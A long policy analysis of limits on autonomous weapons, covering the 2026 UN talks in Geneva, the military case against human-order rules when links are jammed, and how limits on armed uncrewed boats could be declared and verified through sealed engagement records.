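Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions, because humanitarian law already applies in full. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to decide what form this takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, but it has no rule on how long a weapon may search by itself or over how large an area. The clause was meant to fill that gap, even though it set no figures.

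The United States praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. It wanted more time to work out how existing humanitarian law applies, and suggested a mandate of several years with more meetings and specialist subgroups. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they comply, which it called a "confidence building and transparency measure".

American policy already resembles much of what the group discussed, including the limits on time and area. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a system must also be tested again if the way it operates changes, for instance through machine learning. According to 谭, several other provisions of the American directive resemble ones that disappeared from the UN text. The United States may therefore object less to the substance than to other states writing it down. That could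 change when the Pentagon publishes its new directive.

China said only that it supported the continued development of rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept. It had been more specific in a 2022 working paper, in which it proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. One of its criteria for an unacceptable weapon was that nobody could stop it once it had started, so the ban would probably not cover a boat with a working off switch.

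Before the adoption, Turkey opposed any use of the text as a step toward a binding treaty. It said that "must" in the report reflected only each state's existing obligations, and that states should not have to share source code or training data. Turkey read the text as allowing a weapon to perform autonomous functions, including self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has authorised. On that reading, an armed boat could defend itself without a new human decision.

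The ICRC wanted states to negotiate a binding treaty in 2027. It considered the July draft a sufficient basis and warned states not to lose the detail in the measures on human control. Since 2021 it has also recommended limiting the situations in which states use autonomous weapons, for example to those where no civilians are present. None of the other positions comes as close to specifying a kind of place.

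Support for a treaty has grown quickly. In September 2025, 42 states declared the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention. By November, 98 states backed binding rules, although the three counts do not measure exactly the same thing. Brazil told the preparatory meeting that only continuing to deliberate was not acceptable. Panama proposed a maximum of five days if states were only going to talk. Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with political commitments.

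Singapore was more cautious, saying that a binding instrument would hardly be effective if the states with the most significant autonomous weapons stayed out. This objection is only partly convincing when the aim is to protect civilians, since a treaty can influence states that never sign it, as the 1907 mine convention did. It is stronger where two navies face each other, because a limit that binds only one leaves the other's boats free to fire.

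### "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate"

The review conference opened on Monday 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) tracks the wording through the rest of the week. Early on, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, names seven states leading this push: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

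By Thursday evening, all the key phrases were in square brackets, which mark wording that diplomats have not agreed. On Friday the draft became a "framework protocol", a term delegates seemed unsure how to interpret, then a plain protocol, and then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had not authorised him to agree to any negotiations.

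At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The conference ended shortly before five with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which may have no legal force.

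The loss of the reference to restrictions matters for the clause because limits on duration, area and number of engagements are restrictions. States may still include them in the new instrument, but any one of the 128 parties can block them. Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere. South Africa, India and South Korea had warned in September against splitting the work between forums. Supporters could write stronger limits outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto, but those two countries would probably not take part.

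### The gap in peacetime and crises

Even the strongest draft would not have addressed most of the danger in a disputed strait. An autonomous boat limited to 2 square kilometres, 12 hours, one engagement and warship targets could correctly identify a foreign frigate in peacetime and sink it. The attack would almost certainly violate the UN Charter but comply with every limit in the December 2025 clause.

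The formula for wrongful engagements has the same limitation, because it counts only mistakes of identity. In wartime an enemy frigate adds nothing to the total, since it is a lawful target. In peacetime each attack by a weapon that fires on every warship it recognises is wrongful, so one passing frigate adds one wrongful engagement. The fishing boats in the smaller area added only 0.63 in 12 hours.

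Under the December text, human judgement and control were to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", which could have included peacetime law such as the Charter and the law of the sea. The September changes removed that possibility. Human Rights Watch describes the new scope as humanitarian law only, while Brazil and in den Bosch spoke of the international law applicable in armed conflict. Neither version would cover a boat on patrol before any fighting. The convention itself applies only to armed conflict, so a protocol for peacetime would need a wider scope than its parent treaty.

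The December draft also named no border, strait or other crisis area, and it had no provision aimed at escalation. The closest was a recommendation to "mitigate the risk of unintended engagements" through clear controls, guidance and training, which could also prevent some accidents in a crisis. But the draft's rule on investigating incidents covered only possible violations of humanitarian law. If an autonomous boat fired on a foreign patrol by mistake, its owner would first have to decide whether that law applied.

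Supporters of a treaty most want to add a ban on weapons that target people and references to human rights law. These additions would not stop two navies' boats from firing on each other's ships.

A government could still adapt the clause on its own. It could exclude the strait from the perimeter, or set the permitted number of autonomous engagements there to zero until hostilities begin. The boat would then need a human order for every shot, which is the limit a crisis requires. The December draft let each state set that number and did not require states to disclose it to rivals.

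## The military case against limits where communications are jammed

An armed boat that needs a human order for every shot can fight only while orders reach it, and an enemy that expects such boats will try to jam their radio links first. Many officers and defence officials therefore object that limiting autonomy in contested areas takes it away where it is most useful.

Frank Kendall said "If the human is in the loop, you will lose" in a speech while he was secretary of the US Air Force, as reported in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He accepted that people could supervise the AI but thought that trying to intervene would lose the fight. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* adds that the Pentagon is counting on making decisions faster than any adversary. Uncrewed weapons are also central to modern armies.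 Drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes in Ukraine, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Thomas (2026) quotes in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*. An army that relies this heavily on drones would lose most of its striking power if they stopped working whenever the enemy jammed them.

### How jamming breaks an attack

A remotely piloted drone receives commands by radio and sends video back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the drone's receiver picks up both the noise and the commands. Radio power falls with the square of distance. If the operator's transmitter is *D* metres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is *d* metres from it, the noise is (*D/d*)² times as strong as the commands. When the operator is 10 kilometres away and the jammer is 250 metres away, the noise is 1,600 times as strong. The problem gets worse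 throughout the attack because the drone is flying away from its operator and toward the jammer.

Russian forces protect valuable targets with portable jammers that work within about 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses the last 250 metres in nine seconds. If the drone keeps going straight, a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour will have moved 100 metres by the time the drone arrives.

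Communication links also fail without jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal to a low-flying drone, and a satellite company can change its settings. In November 2026, new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, reportedly caused every Ukrainian mission that used it to fail after three days (Kryzhanivska, *Ukraine Drone Brief*, 2026).

Onboard guidance steers the drone in those last seconds. The pilot places a cursor over the target, and software tracks it through the drone's camera and flies the rest of the way. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a warehouse in the occupied village of Borysivka, where Russian jammers had already stopped two ordinary drones. For the third attempt, the pilot and his navigator used a Bumblebee, which has onboard guidance. They agreed on a building and released the drone, which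 lost its link on the way down but still hit the wall. It is unclear whether the explosion harmed anyone.

### Finishing an attack and finding a target

At Borysivka, people chose the target and the drone only completed the attack. American policy would class the drone as semi-autonomous, and a rule requiring a human order for each attack would not necessarily forbid it. But the model clause for border zones in an earlier section would have forbidden the attack, because it bars a weapon from firing once it loses contact. A better clause would let the weapon complete an attack that an operator had already ordered, on that target only and within a fixed time.

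The time a drone flies unsupervised matters because lock-on ranges are growing. One Ukrainian company's guidance module could initially take control 400 metres from the target, and by summer 2025 it could do so from 2,000 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, that lengthens the unsupervised flight from 14 seconds to 72, long enough for a truck to drive 800 metres and enter a village.

A weapon that searches for its own target needs much more authority than one that follows a target its pilot chose. Discussions of jamming often blur this difference. For example, ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* calls last-mile autonomy "an absolute necessity" under heavy jamming, but describes a weapon that may carry a library of permitted targets. Such a library could help a drone keep track of the tank its pilot chose, or let it pick a tank that nobody has seen. Kryzhanivska reports that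 some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator, using a computer that costs about $100.

A drone that gets through jamming does not necessarily reach a military target, as the attack on Kyiv on 2 December 2026 shows. A Ukrainian presidential adviser said that jamming had stopped Russian drones that relied on satellite navigation or radio control, so Russia was now hitting the city practically "at random" with autonomously guided drones. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports at least nine deaths in that day's drone attacks. Russia may not have cared what it hit, so the case does not prove that the software failed.

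The cost of requiring a human order therefore depends on the target:

| Target | What the limit costs when the link fails |
|---|---|
| A fixed site that a person chose before launch | Nothing, since the weapon can fly there alone |
| A moving target that a person chose before the link failed | Nothing, if the rule lets the weapon finish the attack |
| An incoming missile or explosive drone | Nothing, if the rule exempts defensive fire |
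| A moving target that no person has seen | The whole attack |

Ukraine's long-range strikes fit the first row. Before a mission, a Lyutyi drone operator receives a 15-to-20-page plan about a target that others have chosen. CSIS reports that such drones follow routes of more than 1,000 waypoints and compare the ground below with stored images, although the Lyutyi's final approach is still mostly manual.

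In the last row, the weapon has to wait, go home or carry on without attacking until the link returns. One widely used Ukrainian system has a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. It would carry a drone across a jammed area 500 metres wide in 18 seconds, and the pilot could then look for a target again. But Russia also has a belt of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border, which would take 36 minutes to cross at the same speed, longer than many small drones can fly. An armed boat has the endurance to withdraw and come back, but a rival could clear a strait by jamming the boats there so that they withdraw.

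### What the Ukrainian figures measure

One of the most detailed counts of drone sorties comes from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served with a Ukrainian drone team for six months in 2024 and 2025, before onboard guidance was widely used. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43% of sorties hit the intended target and that enemy jamming brought down 31%. If the jammed sorties had succeeded as often as the others, the hit rate would have been about 62%, or 1.4 times as high. The benefit of resisting jamming could be larger, because the team also turned down missions it expected to fail because of interference, bad weather or faults. With those missions included, its success rate was 20% to 30%. Jajcay does not say how many sorties he counted.

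CSIS reports a much larger effect, with autonomous navigation raising success from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian military organisations and companies, some of which sell the technology, and CSIS gives no sample of missions. The baseline is also low. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled pilots at 30–50%, and for them a rise to 70–80% would multiply hits by 1.4 to 2.7, rather than by three or four.

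Manufacturers' claims are weaker evidence. The Bumblebee's hit rate of over 70% comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026). The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told UNITED24 Media that its module made strikes two to four times as effective, but Litnarovych reports the company's claim as two to five times. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) contrasts developers' claims of 80% with mixed reports from frontline commanders. Technicians told The New York Times that AI-guided weapons tended to be brittle and less accurate than weapons under skilled human control.

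The technology has spread quickly since then. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates its large-scale use to 2025 on short-range drones and 2026 on mid-range ones. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) cites 130 mid-range strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May 2026 and concludes that Russian jamming has not kept pace. Nobody has published the number of attempts, so the hit rate is unknown. Drones must also get past air defences. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, estimate that about 10% of strike drones reach well-defended targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*.

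Onboard guidance clearly helps against jamming, though it probably gives a skilled crew less than the fourfold improvement that supporters quote. Most of this evidence concerns weapons that finish an attack on a target a person chose. It is a strong argument against requiring every weapon to break off when its link fails, but it is much less relevant to whether machines should choose targets.

### Fibre-optic cable

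Some drones avoid radio by unspooling a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. Nobody can jam the cable, and the pilot keeps a live picture until impact. These drones made up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine as a whole relies on cable much less than Russia does. The price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to $2,500, while an ordinary radio-controlled drone can cost as little as $350. According to Jajcay, the cable can also snag on obstacles, and the drone cannot easily circle or double back.

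The objection to limits is strongest for mobile weapons far from their operators and weak for fixed guns. A boat that patrols a strait for days could not drag a cable behind it, but a sentry gun on a land border doesn't move, so its owner can bury a cable and keep a person in control despite any jamming.

### Which decisions militaries want to delegate

Ukraine wants to take its soldiers out of direct combat, but CSIS found that people still decided whether to attack and could override the machine. That may change, as Fedorov said in 2025 that Ukraine was trying to develop every stage of autonomy.

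In early 2026 the Pentagon fell out with the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons. SecurityWeek quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that Anthropic offered an exception for each scenario he raised, such as a hypersonic missile or a drone swarm, but that he could not predict every use for the next 20 years. The Pentagon then demanded permission for "all lawful use". OpenAI's contract reportedly bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

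Michael has a point about lists of exceptions in a supplier's contract, which a commander cannot change during a battle. His point applies less to a limit in the military's own orders, because the military can revise those within hours.

China publishes little about which decisions it allows its weapons to make. The Jiutian, a large Chinese drone that first flew in December 2025, is designed to release many smaller ones, which suggests China expects to use more drones than its operators could steer individually.

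### Training in peacetime

Forces that keep autonomous fire switched off in peacetime may not know how to use it in war. Their software could also fall behind. CSIS found that target-recognition models needed constant retraining as the enemy changed its decoys and camouflage. Kryzhanivska cites a Ukrainian analyst who argues that Russia uses attacks on Ukrainian cities to calibrate its AI guidance.

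Test ranges meet part of this need. In one trial that New York Times journalists watched, an unarmed drone repeatedly chased a car across farmland, and the pilot took back control just before impact. But the trial was in daylight, with a single slow vehicle and no branches or power lines in the way. Few ranges can reproduce the conditions in a crowded strait, and a navy that practises its best jamming in the open shows its rival how the jamming works.

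A limit on firing still allows the software to run. With its gun disconnected, a boat in the strait could classify every vessel it met and record when it would have fired. This would give navies realistic data on wrongful shots, which they lack, without killing anyone. The test could not show how well the software works against an enemy trying to deceive it.

According to CSIS, learning to operate the autonomous features takes between 30 minutes and a day, whereas Jajcay describes a basic piloting course of about five weeks. Learning when to distrust the software takes longer, as Patriot crews found in 2003. Commanders would also need regular practice in choosing areas, targets and time limits. They can hold these exercises in peacetime without live autonomous fire.

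### More vehicles than operators

Ukraine budgeted for 9 million drones in 2026, according to Kryzhanivska, and no army could assign a pilot to each of its drones all day. But a human-order rule doesn't require a person to steer every drone. Software can steer and search, and an operator has to step in only when a decision to fire may be necessary.

Suppose three operators share 30 boats, and each decision occupies one operator for three minutes. In peacetime, a vessel approaches each boat once every two hours on average, at random times. A standard formula for telephone exchanges gives a chance of about 3% that all three operators are busy when a new vessel approaches. If a vessel approached each boat every six minutes on average during a battle, the chance would be 81%, and the navy would need 21 operators to bring it back to 3%.

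On these invented figures, the shortage occurs mainly in wartime, so a limit that ends when hostilities begin avoids most of it. The calculation assumes that approaches are independent, but a rival could send ten boats at once in peacetime to overload the operators. The uncrewed boats without an operator would then have to hold fire or leave.

Shorter decisions would require fewer operators but could make their approval meaningless. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before autonomous lethal fire, with waivers for commanders and exclusions for time-critical defence. This might stop operators from approving shots without thinking, but it isn't long enough to check a vessel's identity, and it doesn't help when the link is down.

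### The first minutes of a surprise attack

The hardest objection to answer is that a limit favours whoever strikes first. The attacker chooses the moment, so it can switch on its own boats' autonomy and start jamming just before it fires, while the defender's boats are still waiting for permission.

In one of Michael's scenarios, relayed by Pirate Wires, a swarm of hundreds of drones descends on a military base at night. This is a good reason to exempt fire at incoming weapons from the limits, as many of the proposed limits already do. The exemption is less useful if the defender also needs its boats to attack enemy ships.

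A simple model shows how much a delay can matter. Suppose each side has 20 armed boats, and each boat sinks an enemy boat every ten minutes on average. If both sides start firing together, they are evenly matched. If the defender waits three minutes, it loses six boats before it fires. Under Lanchester's square law, a standard model of aimed fire, the attacker then destroys the remaining 14 and has this many boats left:

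√(20² − 14²) ≈ 14

A one-minute delay would leave the attacker with about nine. The model does not include retreat, crewed ships or shore defences, but it shows why commanders worry about even a short delay.

Preparing the order in advance can shorten the delay. During the crisis, commanders could approve a list of enemy warship classes, a marked area and a two-hour limit, and store these on the boats. A leader would then only have to send a short code. Codes are much harder to jam than remote control, because the video used for remote control may need 2 million bits a second, while a code can be sent at 10 bits a second. At the same transmitter power, each bit of the code carries 200,000 times as much energy, far more than the jammer's 1,600-fold advantage in the earlier example. A 128-bit code would take about 13 seconds to send.

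A stronger jammer could still block the code, and the enemy could destroy the transmitter. Even if the code gets through, a leader first has to confirm that the attack is real, which may take longer than three minutes. Letting the boats decide this for themselves would remove the delay but bring back the danger of a war by mistake, a trade-off that every version of the limit faces.

Kendall (2026) writes in *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* that arms control has to be "meaningful and enforceable". A rival that cheats by secretly leaving its boats on autonomous fire gains the same few minutes' head start as one that openly abandons the limit. It gains little else, since in peacetime it also risks a wrongful shot. A state can therefore benefit from a limit that its rival ignores, provided it prepares for a surprise attack by the rival and does not rely on the agreement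 for protection.

A large navy can plan for this by relying on submarines, crewed ships and shore batteries for its counter-attack, because their commanders can give orders on the spot. A small state may have bought uncrewed boats because it lacks the sailors for such a fleet. If a stronger neighbour is also likely to attack without warning, the small state could lose the war while waiting for a human order, and it could reasonably refuse the limit.

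## How limits could be declared, observed and kept credible

A secret limit can still prevent accidents, because it restricts the navy's own boats. But to change how a foreign captain behaves, the navy has to announce the limit and give the captain some evidence that its boats operate within it. The captain also needs a reason to believe that they will continue to do so.

### Four ways to declare a limit

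The quickest way to declare a limit is for a government to publish a statement, which needs nobody else's agreement and can be as precise as the government likes. But a rival learns only what the government intends now, and intentions change, as when President Trump relabelled parts of Yemen days after taking office. A rival learns more from a statement that is awkward to withdraw, so the government could publish the exact wording and coordinates and promise 30 days' public notice before ending the limit.

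Two rivals can also make matching statements. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and take others off its surface ships. Eight days later the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced similar steps. Neither side could inspect the other's cuts, and American officials later accused Russia of not completing its share. Still, a matching reply shows that the other government has understood the limit and wants it too. It also gives each side something to withdraw if the other cheats. The wording has to match, since a navy that promises only "human control" may think it kept that promise by having a person activate an autonomous boat in the morning.

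A political declaration is a non-binding text that many states can endorse. The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in February 2023, and 47 states had endorsed it by that November, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. Its ten measures include training the people who use military AI, giving each system well-defined uses, testing it throughout its life, and being able to deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways.

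An off switch would be useful in a strait, but none of the ten measures limits where or when a weapon may fire. A navy could follow every measure and still let its boats fire autonomously beside a rival's coast. Nobody checks compliance, and endorsing states promise only to release "appropriate information" about what they have done.

The 2026 outcome of REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI, comes closer to what a rival would need. It calls for audit trails and invites states to consider digital forensics, reviews after operations and crisis communication arrangements. All of this is voluntary. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) notes that the text omits three of the five main recommendations from the summits' expert commission, including a permanent forum for dialogue.

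Even this mild text attracted less support than its predecessors. More than 50 states, including China and the United States, endorsed the first summit's document in 2023. More than 60 endorsed the second in 2024, including the United States but not China. Neither country endorsed the third. It had 35 endorsements on the day, and the list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since grown to 45 states. The content may not be the only reason for the lower support, as delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

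For a disputed strait, whether both opposing states have signed matters more than the total number of signatories. The Spanish list includes South Korea but not North Korea, Japan and the Philippines but not China, Ukraine but not Russia, and Pakistan but not India. Greece and Turkey, which have long-running disputes in the Aegean Sea, are a rare pair of rivals on the list. Hiebert wants middle powers to develop a code of conduct now and preserve it until the military powers see its value. The Aegean would be a reasonable place to try such a code.

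A treaty is the most informative form of declaration, because a government usually has to win over its legislature before joining and give notice before leaving. Needing the legislature's approval also makes treaties slow. The US Senate must approve them by a two-thirds majority, and verification was a major point of contention when the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999 (Altmann 2024, *Verification Is Possible*).

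The UN talks are unlikely to produce a suitable treaty soon. States have given themselves until 2028 to work out a possible accord, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold describes a draft from the November conference that would have had the accord mainly clarify or codify existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin note in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2026) that states could move the talks to the UN General Assembly or outside the UN altogether, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines. Two navies could also make a binding agreement by themselves. The United States joined the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement without seeking Senate approval.

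| Form | What a rival learns | How a state gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral statement | What the government intends now | It publishes a new statement |
| Matching statements | The other government understands the limit and wants it too | It publishes a new statement, and the rival probably does the same |
| Political declaration | What many states accept in general terms | It ignores the text, usually without saying so |
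| Treaty | The government accepts a legal duty | It gives formal notice, often months ahead |

Matching statements are probably the best start for a single strait. They can be as specific as a treaty, and they do not require the rivals to meet, which a government may refuse to do if meeting would seem to recognise the other's claim.

### Why a fire mode is hard to see

Even inspectors in port could not tell which fire mode an armed boat uses, because its gun, cameras, radio and computer are the same in both modes. Gubrud and Altmann wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that converting such a weapon to full autonomy could be as simple as throwing a software switch. They thought inspecting the software would be far too intrusive for any military to accept. Even if a navy allowed it, its technicians could load a different version soon after the inspectors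 left.

Nuclear missiles have been easier to inspect than software. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, and inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Software emits no comparable signal for inspectors to measure. Researchers are learning to interpret how neural networks work internally, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Even with better methods, inspectors would learn only about the version they examined.

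Altmann would find a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles easier to verify, but about 40 countries already own armed drones, and he does not expect them to give these up soon. A rival therefore has to rely on other kinds of evidence:

| What an observer can check | How | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in a zone | Radar, satellites, patrols | What the boat may do there |
| Armament | Photographs, inspections in port | Explosives below deck, and who controls the gun |
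| Marks and transponders | Cameras, radio receivers | False signals, or none |
| Behaviour in encounters | Video, radar tracks | How the boat would respond to an attack |
| Records after a shot | Sealed files | Settings that the boat has never used |

Marks and transponders are cheap, but they show only what the owner wants others to believe. In June 2021, false transponder tracks showed a British destroyer and a Dutch frigate approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while both ships were in port in Odesa. Observers should check the signals against radar, which would expose a false position but not a false claim that a human controls the gun.

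Behaviour gives better clues to a hidden autonomous mode. Altmann lists two: reactions that seem too fast for a human operator, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a plausible number of operators could control. Signal delay makes the first sign fairly precise. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel from a boat to an operator through a geostationary satellite, and the order takes as long to return. If the boat fires within half a second of an event, a remote operator using that satellite cannot have been responding to it.

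However, a fast shot does not prove cheating, because the operator may have ordered it before the event. A cheating navy could also program its boats to wait three seconds before firing, which would hide the violation but give up some of the speed that made autonomous fire attractive.

### Sealed records of each shot

Since nobody can check the mode in advance, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. Their scheme relies on a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. A common type is 256 bits long, whatever the size of the file. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash. Finding another file with the same hash would take around 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

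In the strait, the scheme would work like this:

1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, a camera view of the operator's hands, every command, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. When the operator orders a shot, a device attached to the console calculates a hash of the last part of this record and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because anyone may know its design. The navy keeps the record itself.
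3. The console sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the boat. This box also notes when the gun fired and stores a hash of the boat's own data.
4. An international organisation collects the hashes, either during inspections or through a secure channel. A hash looks like a random string, so a spy who stole the whole collection would learn nothing useful about tactics.
5. If another state disputes a shot, the organisation asks the navy for the record, calculates the hash again and compares it with the one on file. It may also pick shots at random.

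Altmann suggests waiting until the record has lost its military value, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the console beforehand. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

A matching hash shows that nobody has altered the record since the console sealed it. If the order is timed before the shot, and the boat's glass box holds the console's hash, the boat was also in contact with that console. A navy that fired by mistake could not add an order to its file a week later.

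The scheme cannot show that the record was accurate when the console sealed it. A navy could feed the recorder staged video, or let software issue the order while an officer sits with his hands on the controls. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a particular person gave a command. The record also does not show whether the operator thought about the target or simply approved whatever the computer suggested.

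Some shots may also leave no record. A navy could keep unregistered boats, or disconnect a glass box before an attack. If the other side still had wreckage or video, the missing hash would count against the owner. The scheme can help settle a dispute over one shot, but it gives almost no warning of a surprise attack because it records nothing until someone fires. A fleet could wait with autonomous fire switched on for years and pass every check.

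#### Research since 2025

Recent work on verification improves parts of this scheme without solving the main problem. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a "Warhead Passport" that would use cryptography to enforce treaty rules while protecting secrets. A navy could use a simple version of this by hashing each part of an engagement record separately. It could then disclose the order and its time but withhold the video, which might reveal how well its cameras work. It would need to add a long random number to short items, such as an operator's code, before hashing them. Otherwise a rival could hash every possible code until it found a match.

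*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with an extra processor that lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. On a boat, such a processor might let others verify that the chip runs only software that waits for a human order. This would be an advance because they could check the boat's setting before it fired.

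The rivals would first have to trust the chip. One of Aarne and Petrie's solutions is to use two processors from opposing blocs and lock the device if their outputs disagree. That may be acceptable in a data centre, but few navies would put a rival's component in a warship if it could disable the ship in battle. The chip also cannot prove that no other computer is wired to the gun, and even a cheap computer could control it.

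Cheap hardware also makes it hard to borrow verification methods from civilian AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification for large-scale development and deployment, which need many chips, whereas an autonomous boat needs very few. It also notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand "challenge inspections" of one another, but that none has ever taken place. A right to demand engagement records might go unused too, because a failed accusation embarrasses the accuser.

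### Stopping points and the temptation to cheat

Verification is only one reason to keep a limit. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies who can barely communicate manage to limit a war because each side looks for a stopping point that it expects the other to recognise. Rivers, borders and differences in kind between weapons work because they stand out. A rule against all poison gas is easier to keep than a rule that allows a little, since no particular amount is an obvious place to stop. In the Korean War, the United States officially kept its bombing south of the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. Once one side crosses such a line, neither side knows where the next limit is.

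"No shot without a human order" is a good stopping point in one respect, because it is all or nothing. A limit of 30 minutes or two square kilometres is more arbitrary, and a rival may wonder why 40 minutes would be worse. However, violations of the rule are harder to detect than violations of a ban on gas. Soldiers usually find out when an enemy uses gas, but a shell from an uncrewed boat looks the same whether or not a human ordered the shot.

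A navy could make a limit on autonomous fire easier to observe by promising more than it needs to. It could say that its uncrewed boats will never fire first at a crewed vessel in the strait, even on a human order. Any first shot at a crewed vessel would then be a violation, whether software or a person decided to fire. But the navy's operators could no longer use a boat's gun to prevent its seizure. That may be too great a risk for an expensive armed boat, but a navy with many cheap ones could accept it.

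Cheating on a mode limit means secretly leaving the boats on autonomous fire. Let *w* be the chance of war over the coming year, *G* the gain from being able to fire first, *d* the chance that someone detects the cheating, and *K* the cost of being caught. Cheating pays if

*w·G > d·K*

Suppose *G* is worth $1 billion in ships, *K* is $400 million and *d* is 5%. The expected cost of cheating is $20 million, so the limit holds while the chance of war is below 2%. If a crisis raises that chance to 20%, the expected gain is $200 million, and the limit holds only if the chance of detection is above 50%.

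Suppose instead that the navy has promised to keep its boats out of an area, and that entering it would bring the same gain. A rival with radar might detect the boats 90% of the time. On the same figures, this limit holds until the chance of war reaches 36%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern should be general. A limit that is hard to observe can hold in quiet years, when nobody gains much by breaking it, but is least reliable in a crisis. The formula omits one deterrent, the risk that a boat secretly set to fire by itself may shoot a fishing crew and expose the cheating.

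In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann are more optimistic. They argue that records, inspections and national intelligence together would make the risks of cheating outweigh its uncertain benefits, partly because powerful autonomous weapons need large-scale development and testing, which is hard to hide. This is a good argument for a worldwide ban, but not for a limit that covers one strait or ends when war begins. Under such a limit, the navy may lawfully develop and practise autonomous fire elsewhere, so evidence of testing would not show a violation.

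The penalties for being caught may also be mild or delayed. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 missile treaty, but it did not leave the treaty until 2019, and Russia kept the missile in the meantime. Two navies can respond faster because they meet every day. If one breaks the limit, the other can reinforce its patrols, cancel its own limit or close its ports to the offender's ships within a week. The threat is more believable if both sides have announced such steps in advance.

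### Limits on presence and limits on mode

| | Limit on presence | Limit on mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High if the parties agree on coordinates, lower if they dispute the waters | High in words, but "order" needs a definition |
| Detectability | Good by radar and satellite, though small boats can slip through | Poor before a shot, better afterwards with sealed records |
| Speed of reversal | Minutes to hours, in view | Seconds, out of view |
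| Typical innocent breach | Drift, bad weather, a navigation fault | A faulty update or a wrong setting |
| What the navy gives up | Patrols in the area | Some speed, and fire when the link fails |

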